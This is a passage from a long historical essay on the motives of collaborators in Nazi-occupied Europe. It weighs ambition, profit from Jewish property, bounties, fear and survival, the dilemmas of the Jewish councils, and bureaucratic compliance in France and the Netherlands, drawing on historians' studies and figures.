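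Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, objected that the communes were not alike. In the places with the most sabotage, the line ran close to a double-track railway. Railways were what saboteurs wanted to blow up, and more of the track lay on the German side. Within 20 kilometres of the line, the average commune in the German zone had about 1,030 metres of double track, against 370 metres in the Vichy zone. Kocher and Monteiro therefore compared communes with and without such a railway separately. These are the average numbers of sabotage events per commune within 10 kilometres of the line, using Ferwerda and Miller's own count of sabotage:

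| Commune | German zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| With a double-track railway | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| Without one | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Having a railway made a very large difference, while the zone made almost none. The results were similar for armed attacks on Germans and their helpers. Only two of the eight comparisons went in the direction Ferwerda and Miller's theory predicts, and neither was statistically significant.

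Kocher and Monteiro have a strong case against the original finding, but they have not shown that local government had no effect. Only 31 communes within 5 kilometres of the demarcation line had a double-track railway. These averaged 3.4 sabotage events in the German zone and 2.3 in the Vichy zone, which is a substantial difference if real, but with so few communes it could easily be chance. Both teams also excluded communes that the line passed through, because the records do not show on which side an attack took place. By Kocher and Monteiro's count, this removed 106 of the 119 communes within 2.5 kilometres of the line, the ones that matter most for this comparison. Ferwerda and Miller defended their work in a 2015 working paper, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*.

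*Lines of Demarcation* argues more broadly that a natural experiment is only as reliable as the history behind it, which here is the history of how the Germans chose the line. The Germans also occupied the southern zone in November 1942, before the resistance had become strong, so the two zones were already governed less differently by the time most of the attacks took place. Even a perfect comparison would measure only sabotage, which a small minority committed. Most people on both sides of the line took no part in it, and did not work for the Germans either.

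### Those who stayed until 1945

Some collaborators became more committed as Germany's position got worse. The Milice was largest in early 1944. It offered recruits pay and a way out of the labour draft, and some collaborators wanted weapons because resisters had begun to kill people like them. The model can represent these motives as greater losses from refusing.

Someone who has already collaborated also faces a different choice in the model from a new recruit. By the summer of 1944, a Milice man who had tortured resisters could expect severe punishment whether or not he kept serving. For his next decision, *S* was only the extra punishment for continuing, which might be close to zero. With *S* = 0, *R* = 2 and *C* = 2, the threshold is −1, so he would do better to carry on however hopeless the war looked. Thousands of such men fled to Germany with their families as the Allies advanced.

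This does not explain what some of them did next. Early in 1945 the SS sent its French division, Charlemagne, to the Eastern Front with more than 7,000 men, including many from the Milice. The Red Army destroyed most of it within weeks. In April, by the usual account, the commander let those who no longer wanted to fight transfer to a construction unit. About 400 did, but between 300 and 350 went to defend Berlin, which was about to fall, even though the construction unit was safer and they had nothing obvious to gain by refusing it.

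The French volunteers still fighting in Berlin in late April 1945 were probably no longer choosing a side by who they expected to win. Some Germans hoped for new weapons or a quarrel between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, and the volunteers heard the same rumours, but they would have had to be extraordinarily optimistic to think Germany was still a good bet. Some believed in the cause, and others would not leave the men they had fought beside. A few may have preferred dying in battle to facing a French firing squad.

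Most of those who stayed loyal did nothing so dramatic. A Norwegian who joined NS in 1940 and resigned in 1944 could still have been punished for his years of membership. By 1944 his neighbours had probably been avoiding him for years, and many of the people who still spoke to him were in the party.

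## Careers and personal gain

Some collaborators benefited long before anyone knew who would win the war. The new authorities needed reliable mayors, prefects and editors, and the persecution of the Jews let others acquire shops and flats they could not otherwise have afforded. These gains could attract people with no interest in Nazism, but many went to people who already supported it, so it is hard to tell how far ambition alone explains their choices.

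### Posts for people whom the republic had passed over

In the summer and autumn of 1940, Vichy dismissed civil servants it considered politically unreliable, along with Jews and freemasons. Each dismissal opened a post, often for someone who had had little hope of one before. Stanley Hoffmann called the regime a revenge of the minorities, a phrase Paxton used in *Vichy France*. He meant political minorities, such as monarchists, Catholic traditionalists, and socialists who had fallen out with their own party. Few of them could have won power through elections, which Vichy did not hold.

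Technical experts also did well. In *In Defeated France*, a hostile account for the American journal Foreign Affairs, Franck (1942) describes senior officials who had kept their posts while one premier after another fell and had come to despise politicians. After the defeat, they no longer had a parliament to question them. Franck thought they ran the new system rather well because they liked "jobs and power" above everything. He says the business leaders who rose under Vichy had not wanted France to lose, but knew a defeat would remove the old politicians and let them carry out their programme. Even in his account, the ambitious men had ideas about how to run the country.

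René Bousquet, who negotiated the arrests of July 1942, was thirty-one when Vichy made him a prefect and thirty-two when he took over the national police. He had started his career under ministers of the centre-left Radical party, so he doesn't seem to have wanted fascism before the occupation. But the republic had promoted him quickly too, and his career might have gone nearly as well if France had not been defeated.

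About 340 of the roughly 550 new mayors who took office in the Netherlands during the occupation belonged to the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party. Before the war, the government had barred civil servants from the NSB, which kept its members out of many public careers. The Dutch crown appointed mayors, so the Germans only had to take over that power, and from September 1941 mayors governed without elected councils. One of the NSB mayors was Willem Hansen, who in 1943 replaced Meindert Siezen in Vlaardingen, near Rotterdam, until Siezen returned in 1945. Mathijssen (2013), in *Goed of fout. Vlaardingse burgemeesters in oorlogstijd*, asks whether Hansen was in the wrong simply because he was an NSB member. His membership helps explain why the Germans would want him as mayor, but it doesn't explain why he wanted the job.

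Losing status did not by itself make people take such posts. Dutch nobles had been losing mayoralties for decades, yet only eight of the new mayors were nobles, and seven of them belonged to the NSB. The Germans preferred party members, and few nobles seem to have been interested.

Vichy also gave older military officers posts such as food adviser or inspector of police. Franck says these posts carried great prestige but little responsibility. Admiral Darlan favoured navy men for them, and Franck thinks this made the navy more willing to collaborate than the army. Another plausible reason is that the British had attacked the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir, in Algeria, in July 1940 and killed nearly 1,300 French sailors.

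Several Paris newspapers closed or moved south in June 1940, and the Germans decided who could publish in the city and how much newsprint they got. Jean Luchaire, who had run a small magazine and was often short of money, became editor of the daily *Les Nouveaux Temps* and head of the Paris press association, and he lived lavishly. But he had campaigned for Franco-German reconciliation since the 1920s, when it was a respectable cause, and Otto Abetz, the German ambassador, was an old friend who had married Luchaire's secretary.

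Franck dismisses two other writers, Francis Delaisi and Achille Dauphin-Meunier, as needy journalists for whom collaboration was "just a new way to earn a living". Delaisi may have needed the money, but in 1929, eleven years before the occupation, he had already published a book on the economic unity of Europe. A collaborator's opponents are tempted to call him a careerist because then they don't have to answer his ideas.

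### Administering and buying Jewish property

Far more people could profit from confiscated property than from public office. *Aryanisation économique et restitutions* (Prost, Skoutelsky and Étienne, 2000), a report for a French government commission, reconstructs how the confiscation worked. The Germans began it in the occupied zone in 1940, and a Vichy law of 22 July 1941 extended it to the whole country. The authorities appointed a provisional administrator to take over a Jewish-owned business or building. He sold it to a non-Jew, or closed the business and sold the stock. From the spring of 1941, the owner could no longer access the proceeds. The administrator answered only to the authorities, and the Germans threatened to dismiss anyone who worked too slowly.

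Officials opened files on about 50,000 businesses and buildings, for a Jewish population of about 330,000. They reportedly appointed 7,834 administrators. Many handled one or two dozen properties, and one seems to have had more than 300.

The administrator's fee depended on the property. Closing a poor craftsman's workshop usually brought 300 or 500 francs, so an administrator who closed twenty would have earned between 6,000 and 10,000 francs. For comparison, a Polish-born garment maker in central Paris had declared a profit of 26,469 francs for 1940. Administrators could earn more by running a profitable business, and even more by stealing from it. One administrator in the Hérault, in southern France, kept a small butcher's shop open, took 45,000 francs in profits over thirteen months, and fled in October 1943.

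Émile Terroine, a scientist and resister who took charge of returning property around Lyon in 1944, thought poorly of all these men. According to the JTA news agency report *France protected Vichy officials who profited from Jewish assets* (1998), he wrote that the work had greatly increased their often modest wealth and that most had accepted it "to make a profit and help the enemy". But his office was crowded with owners demanding their property back, so he probably heard more about thieves than about honest administrators.

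Prost and colleagues found more varied motives. Some administrators treated the work as a job, some as a windfall, and some presidents of chambers of commerce as a duty that came with their position. One man in the Hérault refused any payment for looking after an owner's personal property. Another administrator, an importer who had lost his trade to the wartime blockade, offered his services and received dozens of files, but lost them when someone denounced him as a freemason. Since Vichy persecuted freemasons, he probably wanted the income more than he believed in the regime.

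Other administrators wanted to get rid of a competitor. JTA's *Aryans hard hit by abuses of expropriation edict, Paris paper admits* reports that a Paris newspaper, evidently Luchaire's, admitted during the war that administrators had falsely declared rival firms hopeless to close them. The newspaper supported confiscation and suggested giving the firms to cooperatives of their non-Jewish employees.

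The people who bought Jewish businesses had equally mixed motives. A friend of a senior official paid 41,000 francs for a business worth a million. Other buyers were unemployed or had lost their homes or premises in the war, and the authorities would not let them open a shop unless they bought a Jewish one. Some were secretly helping the owner, though on paper they could look the same as profiteers. In the summer of 1941, the Jewish shareholders of a large shoe shop in Nice transferred their shares to non-Jews, just before the new law. The manager, who was probably acting with the owner's agreement, fought the administrator in court and got the shop back in March 1944.

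Relatively few people came to the auctions. A buyer could lose everything if a later government cancelled the sale, and by November 1941 some notaries were advising their clients not to buy. Prost and colleagues report that buyers became more hesitant from 1943, when they could foresee how the war would end. By June 1944, the transfer of four out of five confiscated buildings in the Paris area was still not final, although this was partly due to slow paperwork.

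People could also gain without buying anything. After the administrator sold the Paris garment maker's sewing machines, the family fled south. The Germans took their furniture, and the landlord let the flat to someone else. The father died at Majdanek, a German camp in Poland. The next tenant gained a home in central Paris, perhaps without ever asking who had lived there.

### Bounties and police pay

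In 1943, with about 25,000 Jews in hiding in the Netherlands, the German security police began to pay for arrests. TracesOfWar's *Column Henneicke* reports that each arrest earned 7.50 guilders, or twice that if the person had broken regulations. Civilians and Dutch policemen in special units could claim the money, and there was a separate budget for informers. tweedewereldoorlog.nl's *Betrayer's Bounty* describes a surviving receipt for a payment of five times 7.50 guilders.

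The best-known group of civilians was the Henneicke Column. Its leader, Wim Henneicke, was a former car mechanic who had trafficked in stolen Jewish property until the Germans offered bounties for Jews. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nazis Paid Bounty Hunters to Turn In Jews, Book Says*, the historian Ad van Liempt found that the group had 54 men, many of whom had been unemployed or poorly paid. They received about 15 guilders a week plus the bounties. Joods Monument's *Kolonne Henneicke* puts the number of people they caught at 8,500 in just over six months. At 7.50 guilders each, the bounties came to almost 64,000 guilders. If the men shared this equally, each made over 40 guilders a week from it, nearly three times his basic pay.

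It is less clear how this compared with ordinary wages. The Times of Israel's *Dutch bounty hunters preyed on Jews during Holocaust, study shows* reports that the bounty began at 5 guilders, a week's pay for an unskilled labourer, and eventually rose to 40. If a labourer earned 5 guilders a week, even the basic pay was three times that, which seems high for men hired off the street. The rise to 40 guilders also doesn't show how strongly people responded to money, because by then far fewer Jews were left to find.

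In occupied Poland, the Germans also rewarded people who handed over Jews, often with food, vodka or the victims' clothes, although Van Liempt told Israel National News that he knew of no country other than the Netherlands with such premiums. The Dutch column paid its informers only a modest fee, so a grudge or a dislike of Jews may have mattered more to some of them than the money.

Working for the German police also brought privileges. Henri Lafont, a career criminal in Paris, recruited convicts and a disgraced former police inspector into a gang that served the German security services. Its members carried weapons and German identity papers, the French police could not arrest them, and they kept part of what they seized. Few of them are likely to have joined for political reasons, unlike the many Milice men who came from fascist parties.

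### Ambition or conviction

The occupier gave many of the best posts to people who seemed to share its views, so believers and careerists ended up in the same jobs. It is hard to tell them apart by what they said during the war or at their trials.

People could also adopt a belief after they had profited from it. Prost and colleagues quote a petition that six buyers of Jewish businesses sent to the new regional authorities after the liberation. The buyers said they would take no lessons in patriotism from people most of whom owed their place in the French nation to the buyers' kindness. They may always have thought so, but someone who has bought a stolen shop cheaply may also find it comforting to believe that its owner never really belonged in the country.

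Views are better evidence of conviction if a person expressed them before there was anything to gain from doing so. A Dutchman who joined the NSB in 1934 gave up the chance of a civil service career, at least until 1940. If he became a mayor in 1943, he may have enjoyed the salary, but he had not joined for it. A man who joined in 1941 and became a mayor in 1943 could have joined out of conviction, for personal gain, or both.

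Knowing who left when the rewards shrank also helps. Prost and colleagues counted how often one provisional administrator replaced another in their samples of French files, and examined the reasons.

| Area | Appointments that replaced an earlier administrator | Of these, he left on his own initiative | Of these, the authorities removed him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris area | 38.7% | 18.5% | 43% |
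| Rest of northern zone | 21.7% | 23.9% | 45.7% |
| Southern zone | 29.2% | 36.2% | 27.7% |

Multiplying the first two columns suggests that only about 5 to 11 percent of appointments followed a voluntary departure. The share was highest in the south, where Prost and colleagues suspect people accepted the policy less readily. These totals do not distinguish a man who left in disgust from one who found better-paid work. The dates of the resignations would help more, because a concentration in 1943 and 1944, when buyers were also losing interest, would suggest calculation.

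People who still collaborated in 1943 and 1944 were not necessarily believers. In those years, towns whose regiments had served under Pétain at Verdun were still supplying recruits to the Milice and the German forces. *Heroes and Villains* tested whether money could explain why these towns collaborated more than others. It found that money was not enough by itself, though it could have played a part alongside changed political values. The paper proposes that veterans shared Pétain's reputation as a hero of Verdun, so their own standing would suffer if the country came to see him as a traitor. A veteran might therefore have stayed loyal to protect his position, whatever he thought of German aims.

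Leaving a collaborationist job can also give a false impression of a person's beliefs. Robert Brasillach edited the fascist weekly *Je suis partout* until 1943. He left after Mussolini's fall because he no longer believed Germany would win and his colleagues wanted to keep promising that it would. He remained a fascist and wrote for another collaborationist paper.

Effort that brought no extra pay is harder to explain by greed. Van Liempt found that Henneicke's men once travelled for days to capture a three-year-old girl, Floortje Citroen, whom the Germans later murdered at Sobibor. The bounty was the same for a child as for an adult, so men who wanted only money could probably have earned more by staying in Amsterdam. Van Liempt concludes that the men acted out of both greed and hatred of Jews, and knew that their victims would probably die.

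The later careers of senior officials offer some evidence about their motives. Wambach's *Vichy in Baden-Baden* shows that many of Pétain's administrators held high positions in the French occupation of Germany after 1945, working beside former resisters who often objected to their presence. Expertise and merit were central to how the two groups settled their positions. Someone who served Vichy and then helped the republic govern a defeated Germany was probably not deeply committed to a German victory, but he may sincerely have believed that any government needed people like him.

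## Fear and survival

Threats made refusing to serve the Germans more dangerous, while money and promotion made serving them more attractive. A Danish volunteer for the SS could have stayed at home and lost nothing, but a Soviet prisoner who turned down a German recruiter went back to a camp where most of the men around him were dying.

How far someone acted under coercion therefore depends on their alternatives, especially the best one. Coercion is severe when even the best alternative to serving is terrible and the occupier or another armed group has made it so. An unemployed labourer in Amsterdam also had few good choices, but he acted out of ordinary need, since German recruiters had not starved him to make him sign. The cases below range from mild pressure to near-certain death.

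| Person | Likely result of refusing | Other ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian official pressed to join NS | Missed promotion or dismissal | Other work |
| Frenchman drafted for labour in Germany, 1943 | Arrest if caught | Hiding on a farm, the maquis |
| Greek villager in a contested district, 1944 | Attack by one armed side or the other | Leaving home and land |
| Soviet prisoner of war, autumn 1941 | Probably death within months | Escape, at the risk of being shot |
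| Jewish council member in Poland, 1942 | Often execution | Hiding or flight, for very few |

Further down the table, the cost of refusing becomes so high that a person's view of who would win the war hardly matters.

### Soviet prisoners of war

Germany captured 3.35 million Soviet soldiers within half a year of invading, and 2 million of them died within months, according to *Soviet prisoners of war*, a page by Munich's documentation centre on Nazism. Many camps were open fields where men dug holes for shelter. In October 1941, almost 5,000 prisoners died each day. By the end of the war, about 57 percent of captured Soviet soldiers had died (3.3 million of 5.7 million), according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War*. Only 3.6 percent of British and American prisoners died in German custody, so captivity alone does not explain the Soviet deaths.

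The German army released about a million Soviet prisoners to work as auxiliaries for itself and the SS, and some estimates of the total who served reach 1.4 million. About 70 percent of the remaining 4.7 million prisoners died. That death rate overstates how much enlisting improved a prisoner's chances, because recruiters preferred men who were still fit and many auxiliaries died later in the war. But a prisoner in 1941 could see that the men who left with a recruiter were going to be fed.

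The Germans called these auxiliaries *Hilfswillige* ("those willing to help"), or Hiwis. Most cooked, drove, translated or cleared mines, though some fought. Hitler opposed recruiting them, but commanders at the front were short of men and did it anyway. A German order of August 1941 allowed the release of prisoners who were ethnic Germans, Balts, Ukrainians or men from the Caucasus, but not of Russians, who were the majority. A starving Russian therefore had less chance of getting out than a starving Ukrainian, even if he was just as willing to serve.

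A much smaller group became guards. From September 1941 the SS trained recruits at Trawniki, a village in occupied Poland. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Trawniki* reports that the SS trained 2,500 men in the first year, nearly all of them former prisoners of war, and about 5,082 by 1944. They guarded the killing centres at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, drove Jews out of the ghettos, and ran the engines that pumped fumes into the gas chambers. They took part in the murder of nearly 1.5 million Jews, according to the museum's *Photograph of Trawniki Men at Belzec Killing Center*.

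The same article lists several reasons prisoners served, including survival, support for the Nazi cause, hatred of the Soviet government and hope of plunder. Anne Frank House's *Trawniki* gives more weight to conviction and describes those who accepted the SS offer as mainly anti-communist and antisemitic Ukrainians, Latvians and Lithuanians. The Russian historian Sergei Kudryashov studied the guards at the killing centres and found little sign that National Socialism attracted them. He thought most wanted to get out of the prison camps or to better themselves. Both accounts could be partly right. The SS looked for men it expected to be hostile to communism, so conviction would be common among the recruits even if they accepted because of hunger.

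Hunger better explains why the Trawniki men enlisted than what they did later. The first recruits arrived six months before Belzec began gassing people, and the SS meant them to guard future German settlements, so they cannot have known what they would be doing in 1942. By then they had food, rifles and some freedom of movement. Running away was still dangerous, but about a thousand did it. Some instructors reportedly ordered each recruit to shoot a Jew during training, perhaps to bind the men to the SS.

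Feodor Fedorenko's case shows how hard it was for courts to assess such a choice. He was a captured Soviet soldier whom the SS trained at Trawniki and sent to Treblinka in September 1942. After the war he moved to the United States and hid his service when he applied for citizenship. JTA's *Supreme Court in 7-2 Decision Rules That Federenko Is No Longer a U.S. Citizen* reports that a district court found his service at Treblinka "involuntary". The U.S. Supreme Court left that finding in place but ruled against him in *Fedorenko v. United States* (1981), because the law on admitting refugees excluded anyone who had helped persecute civilians, willingly or not. The judges also noted that he had drawn pay, regularly visited a nearby village, and admitted shooting at escaping prisoners on orders.

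The United States deported him in 1984. A Soviet court then convicted him of treason and of voluntarily joining the Nazi side, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nazi Expelled by U.S. Executed*, and a firing squad shot him. Another court had decided that he had no real choice, but a charge of treason would have been hard to sustain against a man forced to serve.

Most of what recruits later said about their choice comes from interrogations like these, in which claiming to have been forced was an obvious defence. A statement by one former Trawniki guard, questioned by Soviet officials after the war, is harder to dismiss. He said "it would have been better for me had I died" as a prisoner of war. The historian Peter Black, who helped the US government track down suspected war criminals, recalls the statement in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Historian Peter Black describes the impact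 of a statement*. Black thinks it was too unusual to have been scripted. The guard had come to think that starving in the prison camp would have been better than what he did to avoid it, so he was not using the camp as an excuse.

### The Jewish councils

The Jewish councils are the hardest case because their members belonged to the people the Germans meant to kill. In September 1939 Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the German security police, ordered his men to set up a council of elders in each Jewish community in occupied Poland and to hold it fully responsible for carrying out German instructions. The councils had to count the population, hand over money and goods, house people the Germans had expelled from elsewhere, and supply forced labourers. They also ran soup kitchens and hospitals that kept people alive. From 1942 the Germans ordered many councils to provide people for deportation, often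 by drawing up lists or sending the ghetto's Jewish police to fetch them.

Some Jewish council leaders refused German orders. Joseph Parnas, the first head of the council in Lwów, would not supply forced labourers, and the Germans killed him in 1941. In Warsaw, Adam Czerniaków had cooperated for almost three years when, in July 1942, the Germans demanded 6,000 people a day for deportation. He could not get an exemption for the ghetto's orphans and killed himself the next day, but the deportations continued.

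Others thought work would save at least some people. Chaim Rumkowski, who headed the council in Łódź, turned the ghetto into a large workshop for the German army, reasoning that the Germans would not kill labourers they needed. In September 1942, when the Germans demanded some 20,000 people, he publicly asked parents to give up their children under ten so that those who could work might live. Other council leaders mainly hoped to gain time, because every month brought a German defeat closer.

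The idea might have worked in Łódź, where about 70,000 people were still alive in the ghetto in the summer of 1944, when the Red Army reached the Vistula, little more than 100 kilometres away. If it had kept advancing, Rumkowski might be remembered as the man who saved them. But it stopped, and the Germans sent nearly everyone left in the ghetto, including Rumkowski, to be murdered. The historian Dan Diner has argued that the councils reasoned sensibly from the false premise that the Germans would put their own economic interest first. The councils also had much less to bargain with than a government like Denmark's, since the Germans could take ghetto labour by force.

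Hannah Arendt, a philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, attacked the councils in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her book on the trial of the SS officer who organised the deportations. She called the leaders' role "the darkest chapter of the whole dark story". She argued that without organisation and leaders there would have been chaos and plenty of misery, but far fewer Jews would have died. Her best evidence came from the Netherlands. By her figures, only 519 of the roughly 103,000 Jews deported from there to the death camps came back, while about 10,000 of the 20,000 to 25,000 who went into hiding survived.

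The gap is enormous, but it does not show what would have happened if the Dutch council had told everyone to hide. The people who hid often had money or non-Jewish friends, and there may not have been enough hiding places for five times as many people. Polish and Soviet Jews had even fewer places to go.

Isaiah Trunk, a historian who had fled Poland, examined the councils one by one in *Judenrat* (1972), using their own records and survivors' testimony. He found that they differed far more than Arendt had acknowledged. Some council heads were corrupt or autocratic, while others worked with the underground. In Minsk, the first council helped people escape to the partisans until the Germans killed its chairman. Trunk concluded that Jewish participation in the deportations made no substantial difference to the outcome in eastern Europe. The German shootings in the Soviet Union support his conclusion,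 because the SS and police murdered whole communities there within weeks or months of arriving, often with hardly any help from a council.

Later research by the Israeli historian Aharon Weiss found that many of the first chairmen of Jewish councils in occupied Poland lost their posts or their lives because they did not do what the Germans wanted. Their successors were on the whole more obedient. So by 1942 some councils were compliant partly because the Germans had removed the people who weren't. Anyone who looked only at the leaders still in office would overestimate how readily people gave in.

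Arendt's critics were often answering a different question from hers. On whether the councils increased the number of deaths, Trunk's answer seems better than Arendt's for eastern Europe, though this is less certain for the Netherlands. But it doesn't settle the moral question of whether a man did wrong by drawing up a list. He might be blameless even if his list made the Germans' work easier, because they would have shot him for refusing, or guilty even if everyone on it would have died anyway. Most historians are now reluctant to judge council members as a group, but they still ask what effect the councils had.

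### Protection from partisans and neighbours

In parts of Greece and the Soviet Union, people accepted weapons from the Germans because they were more afraid of another armed group nearby than of them.

*The Greek Historiography of the 1940s. A Reassessment* describes how German reprisals, famine and the burning of villages helped to create a mass resistance movement in Greece. The largest organisation, the communist-led National Liberation Front (EAM), and its guerrilla army, ELAS, fought rival Greeks as well as the Germans. *Schism in Greek society under Axis occupation* quotes an observer who thought EDES, the main rival resistance group, was more worried about EAM than about the Germans.

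HistoryNet, a popular history site, puts the strength of the Athens government's Security Battalions at 22,000, but archival records give different figures, and some estimates are much lower. An interview published by DW, the German broadcaster, lists many reasons Greeks collaborated, including adventure, Nazi ideology, pay, and property taken from Jews. Others saw collaboration as the only way to protect their families and villages from resistance fighters.

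Kalyvas tested the last explanation in a study of armed collaboration in the Argolid, a region in the Peloponnese. He sorted villages into five zones, ranging from those that the Germans and their helpers controlled day and night to those that the resistance fully controlled. In between were places where guerrillas came after dark and officials were afraid to sleep at home. He then compared where the battalions' recruits came from with each village's prewar politics, the degree of German control and earlier killings by the resistance. German control and resistance killings helped to explain recruitment in a way that prewar politics did not.

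One objection is that the resistance may have attacked villages that already leaned towards the Germans, so the killings would be a sign of collaboration rather than its cause. Kalyvas answers that resistance violence depended mainly on which side controlled the area, and that control depended largely on geography, such as how close a village was to a German garrison. That is a good answer for the Argolid, but ethnic divisions may have mattered more in other regions. The Italians, for example, raised small units of Vlachs in central Greece and of Slavic speakers in the north.

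In the occupied Soviet Union, partisans took food from villages and punished families who worked for the Germans, while the Germans burned villages that fed partisans. Villagers who stayed neutral could be attacked by both sides. In Crimea, the German army armed Tatar village companies from early 1942, partly against Soviet partisans who came down from the mountains for supplies. In Belarus, the Germans later armed selected villages on condition that they kept partisans out.

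In Volhynia, now in western Ukraine, fear of their neighbours quickly pushed some Poles towards the occupier. In the spring of 1943 about 5,000 Ukrainian policemen deserted the Germans, and many joined the Ukrainian Insurgent Army, which began massacring Polish villagers. Some Poles then took the deserters' places in the German police. They had little reason to love Germany, but it was the only power in the province arming Poles. They got rifles to defend their families, and some used them for revenge on Ukrainians.

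### When fear stopped working

These cases suggest that fear could make people serve only if they saw the threat for themselves, had no other practical way out, and believed that the Germans would spare those who served. Soviet prisoners needed little trust because food arrived the same day, while Jewish workers in ghetto factories had to believe that the Germans would still want them alive the next year.

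Many acted on that belief. In Warsaw in 1942, Jews with sewing machines could stay behind to make military clothing, and Ethel Stern's husband bought two for that reason, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. She worked in the factory until the Germans closed it in 1943 and sent her to the labour camp beside the guards' school at Trawniki. The SS had signed a contract with the Schultz company for production there, and new barracks were still going up in September. On 3 November 1943 the SS and police shot at least 6,000 Jewish prisoners from the camp and its branch at Dorohucza, almost the whole workforce. Himmler had ordered the killing after an uprising at Sobibor made him fear the workers more than he needed their labour.

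By then many Jews had stopped believing such promises. The Germans had promised the Warsaw ghetto's Jewish policemen that they and their families would be safe, but deported most of them in September 1942, after they had helped deport most of the ghetto's other Jews. The following spring, Schultz offered incentives to workers who would move to Trawniki, and the SS threatened to shoot those who refused. Only 448 of the 1,500 scheduled to leave by mid-April boarded the trains. When the SS and police came to empty the ghetto on 19 April, with 350 Trawniki guards among them, its remaining inhabitants fought back. Prisoners at Treblinka and Sobibor revolted later that year. They had stayed alive by working, but they knew the Germans would kill them when the work ran out, so obeying would no longer save them.

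After Stalingrad, more Soviet auxiliaries returned to the Soviet side, although the Soviets often shot captured collaborators. Partisans encouraged them by promising to forgive men who brought their weapons. In August 1943 a brigade of former prisoners in Belarus, led by the former Soviet officer Vladimir Gil, killed many of its German officers and joined the partisans with about 2,000 men. The Germans were no longer the only people who could keep those men alive. Hitler responded that autumn by ordering many eastern units to western Europe, where changing sides would be harder.

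Collaborating to survive did not always work. In April 1945 a battalion of Georgians, mostly former prisoners of war, turned on the Germans on the Dutch island of Texel and killed several hundred of them. The Germans sent reinforcements, and the fighting went on for about two weeks after Germany had surrendered. Most of the Georgians died. They may have rebelled out of hatred, or to avoid being sent to the front, but they also knew that they would soon have to answer to Soviet officers for serving in the German army.

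## Officials and police who carried out orders

The Dutch registry clerks and Paris policemen who carried out German orders in 1941 mostly did so as part of their ordinary jobs, without committing themselves any further to the occupier. Most had never joined a fascist party, and they did not face starvation if they refused, as Soviet prisoners did. This kind of collaboration is called *compliance*, and Germany could not have run western Europe without it.

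### How few Germans there were

France had about 40 million people. The historian Tony Judt counted 1,500 German administrators and 6,000 German policemen there, according to a New Yorker review quoted in the blog post *From Louis Menard's "From the Ashes"* (Granneman 2006). EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, in which the historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller compare France, Belgium and the Netherlands, puts the German police in France at about 7,400. The French police had about 100,000 men, 30,000 of them in the Paris region.

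Werner Best, an SS lawyer who later became Germany's chief representative in Denmark, surveyed the occupation administrations in 1941. The figures usually quoted from his survey are one German official for every 43,000 people in Denmark, 5,500 in the Netherlands and 3,700 in Norway. That would mean fewer than 100 German officials in Denmark and about 800 in Norway.

These counts leave out the German army, which had several hundred thousand men in Norway alone. Soldiers could break a strike or guard a bridge, but Germany needed the local administration to identify which families on an Oslo street were Jewish and to run the ration offices.

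The police figures below come from EHRI, and the ratios use rough wartime populations.

| Country | German police | Inhabitants per German policeman | Share of Jewish victims whom local regular police arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 7,400 | about 5,400 | at least 61% |
| Belgium | 1,800 | about 4,600 | 17% |
| Netherlands | 4,700 | about 1,900 | 24% |

The French share includes people who died in internment camps under French control. German police were almost as scarce in Belgium as in France, yet Belgian police made a far smaller share of the arrests than French police did. The shortage of German police explains why the occupiers wanted local help, but it doesn't explain how much help they got.

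### The Netherlands, step by step

In 1937 the Dutch government issued confidential instructions for officials in case of invasion. They were to stay at their posts as long as this served the population, and to leave if their work helped the enemy more. Officials had no good way to judge which it did more, and many had never read the instructions. When the ministers left for London in May 1940, they ordered the secretaries-general, the top civil servants, to stay and cooperate with the occupier. The secretaries-general also wanted to stay because the country had lost its overseas trade and depended on Germany, and because they hoped to keep the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party, out of the ministries.

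In October 1940 the Germans demanded that Dutch public employees declare in writing whether they were of Jewish descent. The secretaries-general at first objected, hinting that the constitution and the Hague rules on occupation did not allow discrimination by race or religion, but then passed the forms on. Nearly all of the roughly 200,000 employees filled them in, and by the usual estimate only a few dozen refused. The judges of the Supreme Court signed too, although their president, Lodewijk Visser, was Jewish. Within weeks the administration had suspended Visser and some 2,500 other Jewish employees.

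A non-Jewish teacher who signed was only stating a fact about his own family. But if thousands of non-Jewish teachers had refused, their Jewish colleagues could have refused without revealing that they were Jewish.

A decree of January 1941 required everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. About 160,000 people registered, and municipal clerks sent their forms to the state inspectorate of population registers in The Hague. Its head, Jacob Lentz, did not belong to the NSB. Before the war he had designed an identity card, but the government rejected it because it thought a compulsory card treated citizens as suspects. The Germans adopted the card in 1941. It had a photograph and a fingerprint and was very hard to forge. Lentz's office kept a matching record of each card so that police could check doubtful ones. Jews' cards had a large J on them. By most accounts, Lentz cared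 more about perfecting his system than about promotion or Nazism. After the war, a Dutch court sentenced him to three years in prison.

In the spring of 1942, lower officials helped send unemployed Jewish men to labour camps in the north and east of the Netherlands. This may have looked like the work relief of the 1930s to someone in an employment office. In March, Hanns Rauter, the head of the SS and police there, told Karel Frederiks, the secretary-general of the interior, that Dutch officials no longer had any say over Jews. Frederiks protested in private and stayed in office. In early October, Rauter had the camps emptied and the men's families arrested, more than 12,000 people in all. The Germans deported almost all of them to Auschwitz that month. By then, an official who had helped fill the camps in the spring could do nothing for the men.

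The deportations from the Netherlands began in July with written call-up orders, which about half of the recipients ignored. Rauter had already centralised the Dutch police under his own command, and by early September regular policemen were going from house to house during the evening curfew to arrest Jews. Within a few weeks they had become so reluctant that the Germans replaced them in this work with special units of Dutch Nazis. Even so, regular Dutch policemen were wholly or mainly responsible for arresting about 26,000 Jews during the occupation.

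EHRI attributes about a third of the difference in Jewish death rates between the Netherlands and Belgium to the local police. Dutch police arrested almost 19 percent of all Jews in the Netherlands, and Belgian police arrested 7 percent of those in Belgium. That gap of 12 percentage points is about a third of the 35-point gap in death rates. The calculation assumes that nobody else would have caught these people, which is doubtful in Amsterdam, where the German police could get the address of every registered Jew.

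### Paris, July 1942

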